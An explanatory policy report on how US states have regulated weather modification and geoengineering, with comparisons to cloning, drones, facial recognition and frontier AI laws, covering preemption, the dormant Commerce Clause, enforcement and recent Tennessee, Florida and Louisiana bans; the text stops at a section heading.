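# What state regulation of weather modification, cloning, drones and facial recognition teaches legislatures regulating frontier AI

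## What can a US state regulate, and why compare these four technologies with frontier AI?

US states have often passed laws on new technologies before Congress did, and sometimes before anyone was using the technology. They have licensed, and more recently banned, attempts to change the weather. They have also outlawed cloning human beings, restricted drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) and limited facial recognition software, which identifies people from images of their faces.

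California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. State laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. The laws mostly require frontier developers, the companies that train such models, to publish and report information. Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, so the future of these laws depends partly on how much the Constitution lets states regulate.

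### The police power

Congress can legislate only where the Constitution gives it the power to do so. States need no such grant because they hold a general power to govern, which lawyers call the police power. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes it as covering regulation for public health, safety and welfare.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of a state's police power in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a dispute over compulsory smallpox vaccination. It held that the power includes reasonable regulations that protect public health and safety. The Court had in mind matters wholly within a state's territory that do not affect people in other states, and it added that a local regulation must yield when it conflicts with federal power. Both qualifications matter for new technologies. Clouds drift across state lines,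 and a company can train an AI model in one state and sell access to it in all fifty.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and it takes three forms.

Express preemption occurs when Congress passes a statute that explicitly overrides state law. Suppose a federal law on electric scooters barred states from setting a battery standard different from the federal one. A stricter Ohio standard would be void, even though a manufacturer could meet both.

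Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left no room for the states. Suppose federal rules covered every stage of building, launching and retiring private satellites without mentioning state law. A court might strike down a Texas licensing requirement for satellites because the federal rules already covered the subject. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment, among other areas.

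Conflict preemption occurs when a state law clashes with a federal one. If a federal rule required a warning light to be red and a Maine law required the same light to be amber, no manufacturer could obey both, and the Maine law would be preempted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has found compliance with both laws impossible even where a company could have asked federal regulators for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. A state law can also be preempted because it obstructs Congress's purpose, for instance by exceeding a federal standard that Congress meant as a maximum.

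The difficult disputes tend to arise when state and federal law have the same goal and the state goes further. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (law professor Michael Herz, The Regulatory Review, 2026) examines one such dispute. John Durnell developed cancer after using the weedkiller Roundup for two decades, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because its maker, Monsanto, had not warned him of the risk. The federal pesticide statute generally lets states regulate pesticides more strictly than federal law does, but it forbids labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this clause barred Durnell's claim because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved a label with no cancer warning. The dissenters thought Missouri and federal law required the same thing, an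 adequate warning, and that the EPA's judgement in approving a particular label might turn out to be wrong.

Herz cautions against reading a general theory of federalism into a decision about one provision of one statute. That seems right, but the case still illustrates how much can depend on a few words in a federal statute.

Where Congress has been less clear, courts sometimes begin with a presumption against preemption, under which federal law displaces the states' traditional police powers only if that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". The Supreme Court has used this presumption inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies to express preemption clauses.

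A preference of the federal executive branch does not by itself displace state law. In a February 2025 opinion on Tennessee's weather-modification ban, the state's attorney general wrote, citing a 2020 Supreme Court decision, that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement priorities of federal officers. Ezel's *Can Tennessee enforce its weather-modification ban on activities like cloud seeding* (2025) reproduces the opinion.

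The Tennessee opinion also applies all three forms of preemption to a single state statute, with different results. The attorney general thought the state could probably enforce its ban against equipment on the ground, because no federal law regulates the substance of weather modification. The Clean Air Act might expressly preempt enforcement against aircraft engine emissions. The answer was uncertain for other releases in navigable airspace. Federal law occupies the field of aviation safety and efficient use of the airspace, so a court would have to decide whether a particular application of the ban intruded on that field. Such opinions do not bind courts, but this one shows how federal law may preempt some applications of a state law and not others.

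Whether Congress should preempt state law is a separate question. Supporters of broad preemption argue that without it, national companies face overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules, and that federal agencies have expertise that city councils, state judges and juries lack. Opponents value the chance to try different policies in different places, and believe citizens can influence state government more easily than the federal government. Some also argue that state laws push Congress to address problems it would rather avoid.

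### The dormant Commerce Clause

States face a further limit even when Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

In the leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of two farming organisations' challenge to California's Proposition 12. Voters adopted the law in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around freely, or from the offspring of those pigs. The ban applies wherever the farm is, and California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost falls on producers outside California.

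The organisations conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and out-of-state producers alike. They mainly argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the majority noted that nearly every state law has effects beyond the state's borders.

Their other argument relied on the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case. Under *Pike*, a court may strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reports that five justices thought the complaint plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and a different group of six thought courts could weigh the burden against the benefits.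 The challenge still failed because three justices believed that judges cannot weigh producers' costs against moral benefits, and two others saw no substantial burden.

*Ross* helps a state that wants to set conditions on products sold within its borders, if local firms face the same conditions. The Congressional Research Service infers that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court weighs a law's burdens against its benefits. That inference may be too confident, because six justices are on record in favour of weighing. The Court also left open what happens when two states impose contradictory requirements on the same company, which a developer selling one AI model nationwide has most reason to fear.

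### How states enforce their laws

A valid law still needs someone to enforce it, and states mostly rely on four tools.

A criminal penalty requires a prosecutor to bring a case and prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Under Tennessee's weather-modification ban, a knowing violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $10,000 a day. In a civil suit, the state attorney general usually has less to prove and asks a court for a money penalty or an order to stop. Civil penalties can exceed criminal fines, as in Tennessee, where the same conduct carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

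An agency licence applies earlier, because the operator needs permission before starting. *Weather Modification* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that ten states had reported weather modification as of July 2025 and that all ten required some form of prior approval.

The last tool is a private right of action, a provision that lets injured individuals sue under a statute. Its use does not depend on any official's budget or enthusiasm. Private suits can become very large. In the Roundup litigation, Monsanto has settled more than 100,000 claims, based on state consumer law and judge-made injury law, for about $11 billion.

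A penalty in a statute is weak evidence that anyone enforces it. Since the early 1970s, federal law has required people who modify the weather to report their activities to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Those who knowingly and wilfully fail to do so can be fined up to $10,000. GAO estimated that 78 percent of initial reports contained at least one error. NOAA officials said they had never imposed a fine, and one state official told the auditors there was "no reason to report".

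### What makes a technology speculative

People call a technology speculative for at least three reasons. They may doubt that it works, mean that nobody uses it yet, or doubt that the harm they have heard about will occur.

These doubts do not always go together. Cloud seeding releases particles such as silver iodide into clouds to increase rain or snow or to reduce hail. It is decades old and several states pay for it, but its effect is hard to measure. In studies that GAO reviewed in 2024, estimates of the additional precipitation ranged from 0 to 20 percent. Solar geoengineering, a group of proposals to cool the climate by reflecting more sunlight, is speculative in every sense. Only four of the 1,084 reports in NOAA's weather modification database in February 2025 described it, yet some state bans cover it.

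The table shows roughly where each technology stood when states passed their main restrictions. For weather modification, that means the recent bans.

| Technology | Did it work? | Was anyone using it? | Had the feared harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud seeding | Partly; effects are hard to measure | Yes, mostly in western states | Unproven |
| Solar geoengineering | Untested at scale | Hardly anyone | No |
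| Human cloning | In animals, not in people | No | No |
| Drones | Yes | Yes, though civilian use was young | Occasionally; most laws anticipated it |
| Facial recognition | Yes, with errors | Yes, police and companies | In part, including wrongful arrests |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes, very widely | Smaller harms yes, catastrophe no |

Frontier AI works and has many users, but the catastrophes that the state laws aim to prevent have not happened, so most of the doubt about it is in the last column. None of the other technologies has quite this profile. This matters in practice because a rule for an existing industry creates defendants and opponents, whereas a ban on something nobody does creates no defendants and few opponents.

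Scholars disagree about whether legislatures should act at such an early stage. Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, argues for restraint. By "inchoate" he means a technology whose development is still unpredictable. Passenger aviation in the 1920s was new but not inchoate, because people could picture how it would operate even though nobody knew whether it would be profitable. Electromagnetism was inchoate when Michael Faraday was working on it, because nobody knew what it would be for. Gervais thinks regulation of an inchoate technology is much more likely to miss its target and may cut off benefits that no one has foreseen. He makes an exception where the precautionary principle applies, meaning the possible harm is serious enough to justify acting before the evidence is complete. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also defends "doing less" and argues for letting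 courts adapt general law case by case.

But, as Gervais himself acknowledges, a technology is easier to shape before jobs and investment depend on it. Courts also usually act after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the harm is very large or irreversible. For such extreme risks, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends planning around specific scenarios before they happen. A possible compromise is the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An essay in Lawfare that is otherwise sceptical of early regulation favours limits on a law's duration, though it adds that doing nothing may be best.

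### Four questions for each case

The history of the four technologies can inform this argument, if one asks the same things of each:

1. Why did the legislature act? It may have been responding to an injury, a scientific announcement, public suspicion or an industry's request.
2. Did anyone enforce the law, and with which tool?
3. What did federal law displace, and what did it leave to the states?
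4. What did the law do if nobody was ever punished under it?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. A symbolic law is one whose main effect is to express a position, whatever its effect on the conduct it names. A lack of prosecutions does not prove that a law is symbolic. Everyone may have obeyed it, investors may have taken their money elsewhere, officials may never have looked for violations, or nobody may have wanted to do what it forbids. Court records look the same in each case, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as cancelled projects, company policies and the behaviour of people in states without the law.

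## How did states regulate cloud seeding before the recent bans?

States began to regulate cloud seeding in the early 1950s, when its promoters promised far more than meteorologists thought possible. *Make It Rain* (Harper 2017), a history of American weather control, describes how eminent scientists from other fields, including the chemist Irving Langmuir and the mathematician John von Neumann, persuaded federal leaders that controlling the weather was a matter of money and laboratory time. Meteorologists still had trouble forecasting 36 hours ahead, and doubted that anyone could control the weather over even a few hundred acres.

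State legislators had to write rules while this argument went on. By 1970, 29 states had some kind of law on weather modification, according to law professor Davis's survey, *State Regulation of Weather Modification* (1970). Some of these laws did little more than declare the legislature's interest in the subject, while others required a licence. South Dakota's weather control commission had issued rules by 1953, and Florida required licence applicants to show that they had enough money and to publish notice of their plans.

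In some states, such as California, applicants listed their own qualifications, and no official decided whether they were competent, honest or solvent. Wyoming accepted only registered professional engineers, a qualification that Davis considered irrelevant to the work.

### How a permit system works: Texas

Texans tried rainmaking during the severe drought of the 1950s, and some projects continued into the 1960s. These efforts prompted a 1967 law on weather modification, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *A Summary of Rain Enhancement Operations in Texas*.

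Under that law, an operator first needed a licence, which depended on technical competence, and then a permit for each operation. Other states with a lot of seeding adopted the same two-part arrangement. North Dakota still uses it, according to the North Dakota Department of Water Resources' *Weather Modification License and Permits*.

Permit systems usually include public notice, so that people who might lose rain or get too much of it can object before seeding starts. Most states relied on published notices, which Davis thought often failed to reach the public, but Montana required an open hearing in the affected area.

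After the work, a Texas licensee filed a completion report. These reports help officials check that operators followed their permits, and they add to what scientists know about seeding.

The Texas law also gave operators protection from liability in return for getting properly licensed. Courts treat some activities, such as blasting with explosives, as so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for any harm, however careful they were. Texas exempted licensed seeding from this rule. A farmer who lost a crop would have to prove both that the seeding caused the loss and that the operator had been careless or had meant to do harm.

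### The farmers' revolt in Pennsylvania and Maryland

In the Appalachians, the pressure for regulation came from people who wanted seeding stopped. Time's *Agriculture* describes a dispute in the area where Pennsylvania, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia meet. After a year of heavy hail damage, fruit growers there formed the Blue Ridge Weather Modification Association in 1957 and hired a firm to prevent hail. The firm released silver iodide from two aircraft and from generators on the ground. When the worst drought in a generation followed, hundreds of farmers blamed the seeding, and some threatened to shoot at the planes. In Mercersburg, Pennsylvania, somebody cut down 138 of one grower's plum trees, and he left the association.

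Most meteorologists thought both groups were wrong. University of Arizona scientists had studied seeding from 1957 to 1960 and found no statistically detectable effect. The seeding firm also pointed out that the drought covered much of the northeastern United States.

Ayr Township, in Fulton County, Pennsylvania, banned weather modification by ordinance. The ban led to *Township of Ayr v. Fulk*, the only criminal case in Davis's list of weather modification litigation. A justice of the peace ruled against the accused seeder, who appealed to the county court, as Judge MacPhail (1968) recounted in a related civil suit.

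In November 1965, Pennsylvania passed an act that let county commissioners ban cloud seeding by resolution. In January 1968, it repealed that act (Pennsylvania General Assembly, *3 Pa. Stat. § 1117*, 1968) and replaced it with a statewide licensing law.

The new law resembled the Texas one in form, but its terms were much harsher. Anyone who possessed seeding equipment had to register with a state board unless they worked for a licensee, according to FindLaw's *When license registration required*. Applicants had to post a bond. If the board decided that a licensee had caused a drought, the licensee had to compensate farmers, apparently even if nobody had been careless. The law banned lightning suppression outright. Davis concluded that legislators had designed it, and a near-copy in West Virginia, to end weather modification.

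Nobody ever applied for a Pennsylvania licence, and the board never investigated unauthorised seeding, according to a spokesman for the state's agriculture department in NewtownPANow's *State Senator Targets Weather Modification* (2024). The board does seem to have made an effort at first. Lancaster Farming (1969) reported in May of that year that it had put up signs at airports warning that cloud seeding was prohibited, had sent some to airports in Maryland, and would watch suspected areas from the air. The flights may have found nothing, or the department may have forgotten them.

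The lack of applications does not show how much effect the law had. A fruit grower in 1968 faced an expensive licence, furious neighbours and poor evidence that seeding prevented hail. Any one of these alone might have made the grower give up.

Maryland banned all cloud seeding in March 1965. The act's preamble, in the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1965* (1965), cites drought, "unfortunate incidents of violence" and a conflict between orchardists and farmers that "cannot be reconciled". Legislators noted that many people blamed seeding for the drought, but did not find that it was the cause. They wanted to prevent further conflict until studies by Congress and others could settle the question.

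Maryland's ban on cloud seeding carried a maximum penalty of three years in prison and a $1,000 fine, and it expired on 1 September 1967. A temporary ban makes sense if better evidence is coming, but the act neither ordered nor paid for any research, and it stopped anyone from testing seeding in Maryland. After it expired, legislators passed another ban, and the text printed in the Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1968* (1968) contains no findings about drought or science. Legislators later extended the second ban to September 1971.

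Maryland's ban was gone by January 1982, when a list of state weather modification laws printed with Davis's *Weather Resources Law at Sunset and High Noon* had no entry for the state. In 1983 the Maryland General Assembly let three counties, Frederick, Garrett and Washington, license seeders and require reports from them. An earlier version of the bill, parts of which survive in the General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1983* (1983), would apparently have imposed a two-year ban on seeding in four counties by anyone who did not comply with federal reporting rules. The law that passed has no expiry date, and the counties' licensing power was still in the state code in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

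Neighbouring Delaware took the opposite view of the science. When the Delaware General Assembly funded a three-month seeding trial, it declared in *Chapter 263* that seeding increased precipitation by 10 to 30 percent and had no negative effect downwind. Both states had written their views into law, and the evidence was too weak to refute either.

### Why lawsuits failed

People who believed that seeding had harmed them could sue, but they rarely proved that seeding was the cause. A plaintiff has to show what the weather would have been without seeding. Rainfall naturally varies so much that a drought or flood after seeding proves little, and even careful studies produce different estimates of how much precipitation seeding adds.

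In 1950 the owners of a resort in the Catskill Mountains tried to stop New York City from seeding clouds over its reservoirs. The judge refused because they had not shown any harm. Victims of a 1955 flood at Yuba City, California, sued an electricity company and the firm that had seeded clouds for it in the Sierra Nevada, but did not prove that the seeding had contributed to their losses.

The Pennsylvania farmers' suit against the Blue Ridge association failed in 1968 for the same reason. The judge thought that landowners had a property right in the clouds and the water in them, and that private seeders could not benefit themselves by harming their neighbours. But he refused to order the seeding to stop because the farmers had not proved that it had harmed them.

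Ranchers in west Texas did better in the late 1950s, when they persuaded a court to temporarily halt a hail suppression programme that local farmers were paying for. The trial judge relied heavily on the ranchers' testimony that seeding drove the rain away. Davis thought the judge had got the facts wrong, since scientific evidence suggested that hail suppression does not reduce rainfall when done properly. As of 1970, neither the ranchers nor anyone else had proved a loss for which a court could award money.

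This is a good argument for permits, since an official can refuse or limit a project without proving that it has hurt anyone. Pennsylvania tried to avoid the courts by letting its board decide who had caused a drought. Davis saw "the germ of a good idea" in this approach, because expert administrators might handle the evidence better than judges who would see only one such case in a career. But the board would still have needed a way to tell a drought caused by seeding from a natural one.

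Davis also expected claims to become easier to prove as the technology improved, partly because plaintiffs could use the operators' own records. That would give operators a reason to keep as few records as possible.

### Sunset review in Illinois

By the late 1970s many states were reviewing whether they still needed their regulatory agencies. A 1979 Illinois law scheduled the state's Weather Modification Control Act for repeal in October 1981. The governor and the state budget office reported on how the regulators had performed, and a committee of legislators and the governor's appointees made a recommendation.

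The legislature kept the act for another ten years but simplified it. Davis reports that it dropped the professional licence and moved regulation to the natural resources department. It also replaced a board of interest-group representatives with the heads of three state agencies or their nominees. After a similar review, Wyoming abolished its weather modification board in 1981 because the board had so little to do, and the state engineer took over its work.

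Unlike Maryland's expiry dates, these reviews involved checking whether the regulators were doing anything useful. They were less suited to rare but serious dangers, because a board with no applications may be unnecessary or may be deterring dangerous projects. Davis observed that agencies with little business made ideal targets for abolition.

### The federal reporting law

The National Science Foundation required reports from weather modifiers until Congress repealed its power to do so in 1968. After that, operators without federal contracts had little reason to report. A foundation official told Davis that most of those who kept reporting voluntarily were federal contractors.

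The Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972 restored the duty to report. Operators have to notify NOAA at least ten days before they start, report while they are working, and file a final report within 45 days of finishing. NOAA must keep the records and make them public as far as practicable. Its officials emphasise that they oversee the reporting, not the weather modification itself.

For its February 2026 audit, GAO randomly sampled 111 files, about a tenth of NOAA's public database. Auditors checked them for 16 items that the regulations require, including dates, names, maps and quantities of material. GAO estimated that 78 percent of initial reports contained an error (95 percent confidence interval of 68 to 86 percent). About a third of initial reports had no map, and slightly more had an incomplete one. Only 21 percent of interim and final reports had an error, perhaps because their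 form is simpler and needs no attachments.

An "error" here means a missing or incomplete item. The auditors did not check whether the reports were true, and their estimate leaves out reports that nobody filed. They looked for unfiled reports by comparing the database with state records, and in four of ten states they found publicly reported activities that were missing from the database. NOAA may have been responsible for some of the gaps, since two operators had evidence of sending reports that the auditors could not find.

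NOAA had no written guidance for the staff who reviewed reports, and those staff did not actively look for missing ones. The forms had hardly changed since 1974. Operators had to state how much of each chemical they used, but the form did not specify a unit, so one could answer in grams and another in pounds. Some NOAA officials said they did not use the database in work that might have benefited from it, such as forecasting. The agency had no dedicated budget for this work. It accepted GAO's recommendations to write guidance, improve the instructions and contact operators regularly.

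A disclosure duty can produce many reports even when nobody checks compliance. Operators filed hundreds although NOAA never fined anyone, but neither scientists nor the public could rely on them. Larger fines would not have helped much while officials did not routinely check for what was missing.

Regular sampling would be an easy improvement, because a check of 111 files was enough to expose the problem. Finding unreported projects is harder. The auditors could do it only because some states kept their own records, and regulators may have no such independent source when AI developers report their own incidents.

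GAO suggests that poor public information may also have contributed to cancelled projects and to the recent state bans. Its evidence comes mostly from interviews, but in one clear example, city officials stopped a solar geoengineering project because they lacked information about it. They had not known that NOAA collected reports.

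## What happened after Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana banned weather modification?

Tennessee banned weather modification in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. The three laws cover cloud seeding, as Maryland's 1965 ban did, but they also cover solar geoengineering. The Florida and Louisiana acts have no expiry date. As of December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have brought a case under any of the three laws.

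### What the laws prohibit

The three laws use similar words. Tennessee's bans putting chemicals, devices or other material into the air with the "express purpose" of changing the temperature, the weather or the strength of the sunlight. The ban is part of the state's Air Quality Act, so a violation carries that act's daily fines. Officials can also treat a violation as a public nuisance and stop it, according to the attorney general's opinion that Ezel reproduces.

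The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) adds "climate" to the list of forbidden purposes and makes a violation a felony. Under the old law, seeding without a licence was only a misdemeanour. Under the new act, the maximum fine is $100,000, and individuals also risk prison. Aircraft operators face up to five years in prison but a maximum fine of only $5,000.

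The Florida act repealed thirteen sections of that older law, including those on licences and record-keeping. It also seems to have removed the environmental department's duty to study weather modification.

Louisiana repealed its licensing chapter too. Its act, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2025), adds the ban to a list of prohibitions in the state's environmental code and sets no separate penalty, so the code's general penalty applies. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 30:2025*, that is a civil penalty of up to $32,500 for each day of violation, plus the state's costs in dealing with the damage. The ban exempts firefighting chemicals and the spraying of seeds, fertilisers and pesticides below 1,000 feet, although pesticide spraying hardly needed an exemption because it isn't intended to change the weather.

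All three laws ban only acts done for the "express purpose" of modifying the weather. An airline burns fuel to carry passengers, so it does not break these laws even if its contrails warm or cool the ground.

### What the sponsors wanted

Many supporters of the bans believed in "chemtrails", the theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain secretly sprayed chemicals. The trails are in fact contrails, which form when hot, humid exhaust meets very cold air. About ten percent of Americans believe the theory, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026). In the Louisiana debate, state representative Kimberly Landry Coates cited "big white lines" in the sky as evidence that the government was manipulating the weather (Latin Times, 2025).

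A second motive was distrust of federal agencies. According to Serrano's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law*, the preamble to Tennessee's bill asserted that the federal government may conduct geoengineering experiments. People can suspect this without believing in chemtrails, and the government did try to weaken hurricanes in the 1960s. The Environmental Protection Agency now says it knows of no one who has formed contrails over the United States to change the weather, but its denial is unlikely to reassure people who distrust federal agencies.

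The third motive, concern about private companies, has the best factual basis. The environmental news site Grist reports that a start-up called Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. The EPA has demanded information from at least one such company but has written no rules for solar geoengineering. Hester and Segall find that no federal agency clearly has the power to approve or refuse a release. Ileana Garcia, who sponsored Florida's ban, complained of "a lot of unauthorized activity that is currently not regulated" (The Daily Climate, *Florida moves to criminalize climate engineering and chemical weather experiments*).

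These motives are hard to separate because the same people often expressed more than one. In July 2025 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote to the state's airports about "private contractors, corporate experiments, or climate extremists". He claimed in the letter that someone was spraying toxic particles on Floridians. He also suggested that cloud seeding might have contributed to a flood in Texas that killed at least 135 people. Meteorologists ruled this out, according to *Florida’s attorney general said state is ‘under attack’ from weather modification* (Tuquero, 2025). An aerospace engineer whom Tuquero consulted read the law more charitably, as a way to get ahead of a future problem.

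### How far into the air a state ban reaches

Four Tennessee senators asked the state's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, whether Tennessee could enforce its ban in federally controlled airspace. Skrmetti answered in Opinion 25-006, issued in February 2025, that it depends on where the release starts and what is released.

A state's legal case for a ban is strongest when the equipment is on the ground. Courts let states decide where airports may be built, even though the planes using them fly in federal airspace. Federal law barely regulates weather modification itself, and the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter pollution limits than the federal ones. Someone who burns silver iodide in a generator on a Tennessee hillside would therefore have little chance of escaping the ban by citing federal law.

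The state's legal position is weakest on aircraft engine emissions, because the Clean Air Act forbids states to enforce any standard for them that differs from the federal one. The risk of preemption is greatest where a state rule would force changes to the aircraft. Skrmetti doubted that this would come up often, because a seeding aircraft releases its material separately from its exhaust. His opinion cites a 2011 article on this point by Tracy Hester, who later co-wrote the case against the bans.

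Other releases from aircraft, such as silver iodide from a flare on the wing, are harder to classify. Under a federal statute, the United States has "exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, but Skrmetti read this as excluding other countries, not the states. Federal control of aviation safety is a more serious obstacle. However, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on drones suggests that states have more freedom to restrict what an aircraft does than where it flies, and a ban on releasing chemicals restricts what it does. Skrmetti concluded that a court would probably allow some enforcement in the air but might block it in particular cases.

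A seeding firm could fly in from a neighbouring state without using any equipment on the ground in Tennessee. Tennessee would then have to rely on this part of its authority, which is the least certain.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026) extended the state's ban to releases "by the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine", the category that Skrmetti thought most open to preemption. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 2 and the House 74 to 22, and became law without the governor's signature, according to its history in the Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026). It took effect on 1 August 2026.

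The amendment probably changes little. Airlines still aren't trying to alter the weather, which is the purpose the law forbids, and anyone who did put chemicals in jet fuel for that purpose could argue that the Clean Air Act overrides the state's ban. But the amendment closely matches the chemtrail theory, whose believers think the chemicals come out with the exhaust.

### What enforcement found

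Florida set up two ways to find violations, one of which relies on airports. Since October 2025, every public-use airport has had to tell the state transport department each month whether it has seen any aircraft equipped to change the weather. An airport that does not report can lose state funding.

The Orlando television station News 6 obtained the reports for October and November 2025. Every airport had answered "No" to every question. Staff told the station they were not sure what to look for or how long they would have to keep filing the reports.

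The airport reports are weak evidence that no weather modification took place. The staff who file them have no clear idea what seeding equipment looks like. The reports also cover only public-use airports, so they would not include someone who released a balloon of sulphur dioxide from a field.

Florida also invited the public to report violations online or by phone, post or email. By early 2026 its environmental department had received more than 20,000 complaints, at least 80 a day, according to the Jacksonville broadcaster WOKV. The department found no evidence of weather modification in any of them and said many people had mistaken ordinary clouds or contrails for something else.

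The department forwarded "numerous" complaints to the state's health department. WOKV asked what the health department had done with them and how much the hotline cost, but had received no answers when it published its report. WOKV's meteorologist, Corey Simma, thought the hotline could be useful if officials explained to callers what they had seen, but expected that many would not change their minds.

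Residents had sent the Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality more than 400 reports of suspected weather modification by the end of 2025, according to WBRZ's *LDEQ received hundreds of 'chemtrail' reports since summer, report shows*. One described trails in the shape of the Acura logo. Louisiana's law requires the department to collect and publish the reports, but the department does not act on them. Its online form, *Act No. 95 Weather Modification Reporting*, says that no investigator will contact people about any findings.

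Louisiana's count therefore cannot show whether anyone has broken the law. Florida's is more informative because officials screened the complaints, but people on the ground can hardly tell what a high-altitude aircraft is releasing, or why. In both states, the number of complaints mostly reflects how many people find contrails suspicious.

The lack of violations in Florida does not show that the ban deterred anyone either, because the banned activity had hardly ever occurred there. Hester and Segall say it never had, but Tuquero notes that citrus growers in three counties tried cloud seeding in 1957. They soon gave up, and nobody ever applied for a licence under the law that Florida passed that year.

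Florida's clouds are also poorly suited to weather modification. They contain little of the supercooled water that seeding relies on, according to Paquita Zuidema, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Miami. The state's marine clouds rain out too quickly for marine cloud brightening, a form of solar geoengineering that sprays sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight.

### The case against the bans

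Critics' best objection is that the laws cover too much. None sets a minimum quantity. Hester and Segall point out that a few pounds of particles released in a controlled experiment would endanger nobody, yet in Florida the scientist responsible would commit the same felony as a company that released thousands of tonnes. Read literally, the Florida act might even cover a restaurant that cools its terrace with a mist of water, since water is a substance and the express purpose is to lower the temperature. No sensible prosecutor would bring that case, but a criminal law should not rely so heavily on prosecutors' judgment to exclude such cases.

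Hester and Segall also warn that some bills could make it a crime for a university researcher to run a climate model. This may be true of bills that failed, but it isn't true of the three laws that passed, which apply only to releases into the atmosphere.

In *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, argues that only field experiments can show whether solar geoengineering would harm people's health or crops. It adds that laws based on misinformation make the misinformation more credible. Both arguments are plausible, but neither the Federation nor Hester and Segall name an experiment that any of the three bans stopped. If scientists avoided these states, it may have been because they had no reason to work there, rather than because of the bans.

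The cost of enforcement is also uncertain. Florida's airports and environmental department spent time on reports that found nothing, but there is no public total of what this cost. Hester and Segall cite an estimate of $500,000 a year for airspace monitoring under a Wyoming bill that did not pass.

Their last objection is that a ban gives a state less control than a permit system. Under a ban, officials cannot ask for monitoring data or attach conditions to a small experiment. Florida's history weakens this argument, because 68 years of licensing produced no applicants and no data. The argument is stronger in a state where somebody wants to do the research.

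### The permit alternative

Hester and Segall propose that states require permits for large releases but not small ones. Their model bill for Texas applies only to deliberate releases into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above most weather. The state's environmental agency would decide how large a release must be for the law to apply. Computer modelling, laboratory work and small outdoor tests would need no permit. Texas would continue to regulate cloud seeding under its existing system.

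An applicant would have to describe the release, assess its risks, submit plans for monitoring it and carry liability insurance. The agency would give 60 days' notice and hold a public hearing. It could grant the permit only if allowing the release carried substantially smaller risks and substantially greater benefits than refusing it. Permits would limit the quantity, altitude and location of each release, and include a procedure for stopping it in an emergency.

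The agency could fine violators up to $50,000 a day for each violation, and releasing material without a permit would be a felony. The bill also has a private right of action, so an affected person could sue a violator, or sue the agency for failing to do something the law requires.

Two prominent environmental law professors, Edward Parson and Michael Gerrard, praised the proposal in SRM360's *Beyond the Ban*. Both have some connection to it. Gerrard commented on a draft, and Hester and Segall cite Parson's earlier work as a possible basis for the threshold.

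The proposal has a gap that its supporters do not mention. The Federation of American Scientists gives Make Sunsets and University of Washington researchers, who planned a test of marine cloud brightening in Alameda, California, as examples of experimenters who failed to win public support. The model bill would probably cover neither, because marine clouds are far below the stratosphere and Make Sunsets' balloons are unlikely to exceed a threshold based on substantial environmental harm. Both would then face only the federal duty to report to NOAA, and GAO found that NOAA hardly checks compliance. Requiring a short public notice to the state before any outdoor release, however small, would fill most of this gap with little added burden.

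The model bill also forbids any release that changes a county's precipitation by more than ten percent. The agency would have to decide when a release has done this, a task as hard as the one Pennsylvania gave its weather board in 1968.

A permit will not satisfy sponsors who object to the activity itself. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, supported the Senate's version of the ban but criticised the House's because it might have allowed some geoengineering, The Daily Climate reports. Insurance and a monitoring plan do not address the objection that people living below have not consented. Sponsors can also argue that a ban is simple, that the state need not hire new experts, and that legislators can lift it if research elsewhere turns out well.

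Ron Winterton, a Utah senator, said residents were "probably the experimental lab rats" and that the state should "get out in front of this". He seemed to think the spraying had already begun, for which there is no evidence. But the argument for acting early does not depend on that belief, and supporters of precaution make the same argument about other technologies.

### Why most of the bills failed

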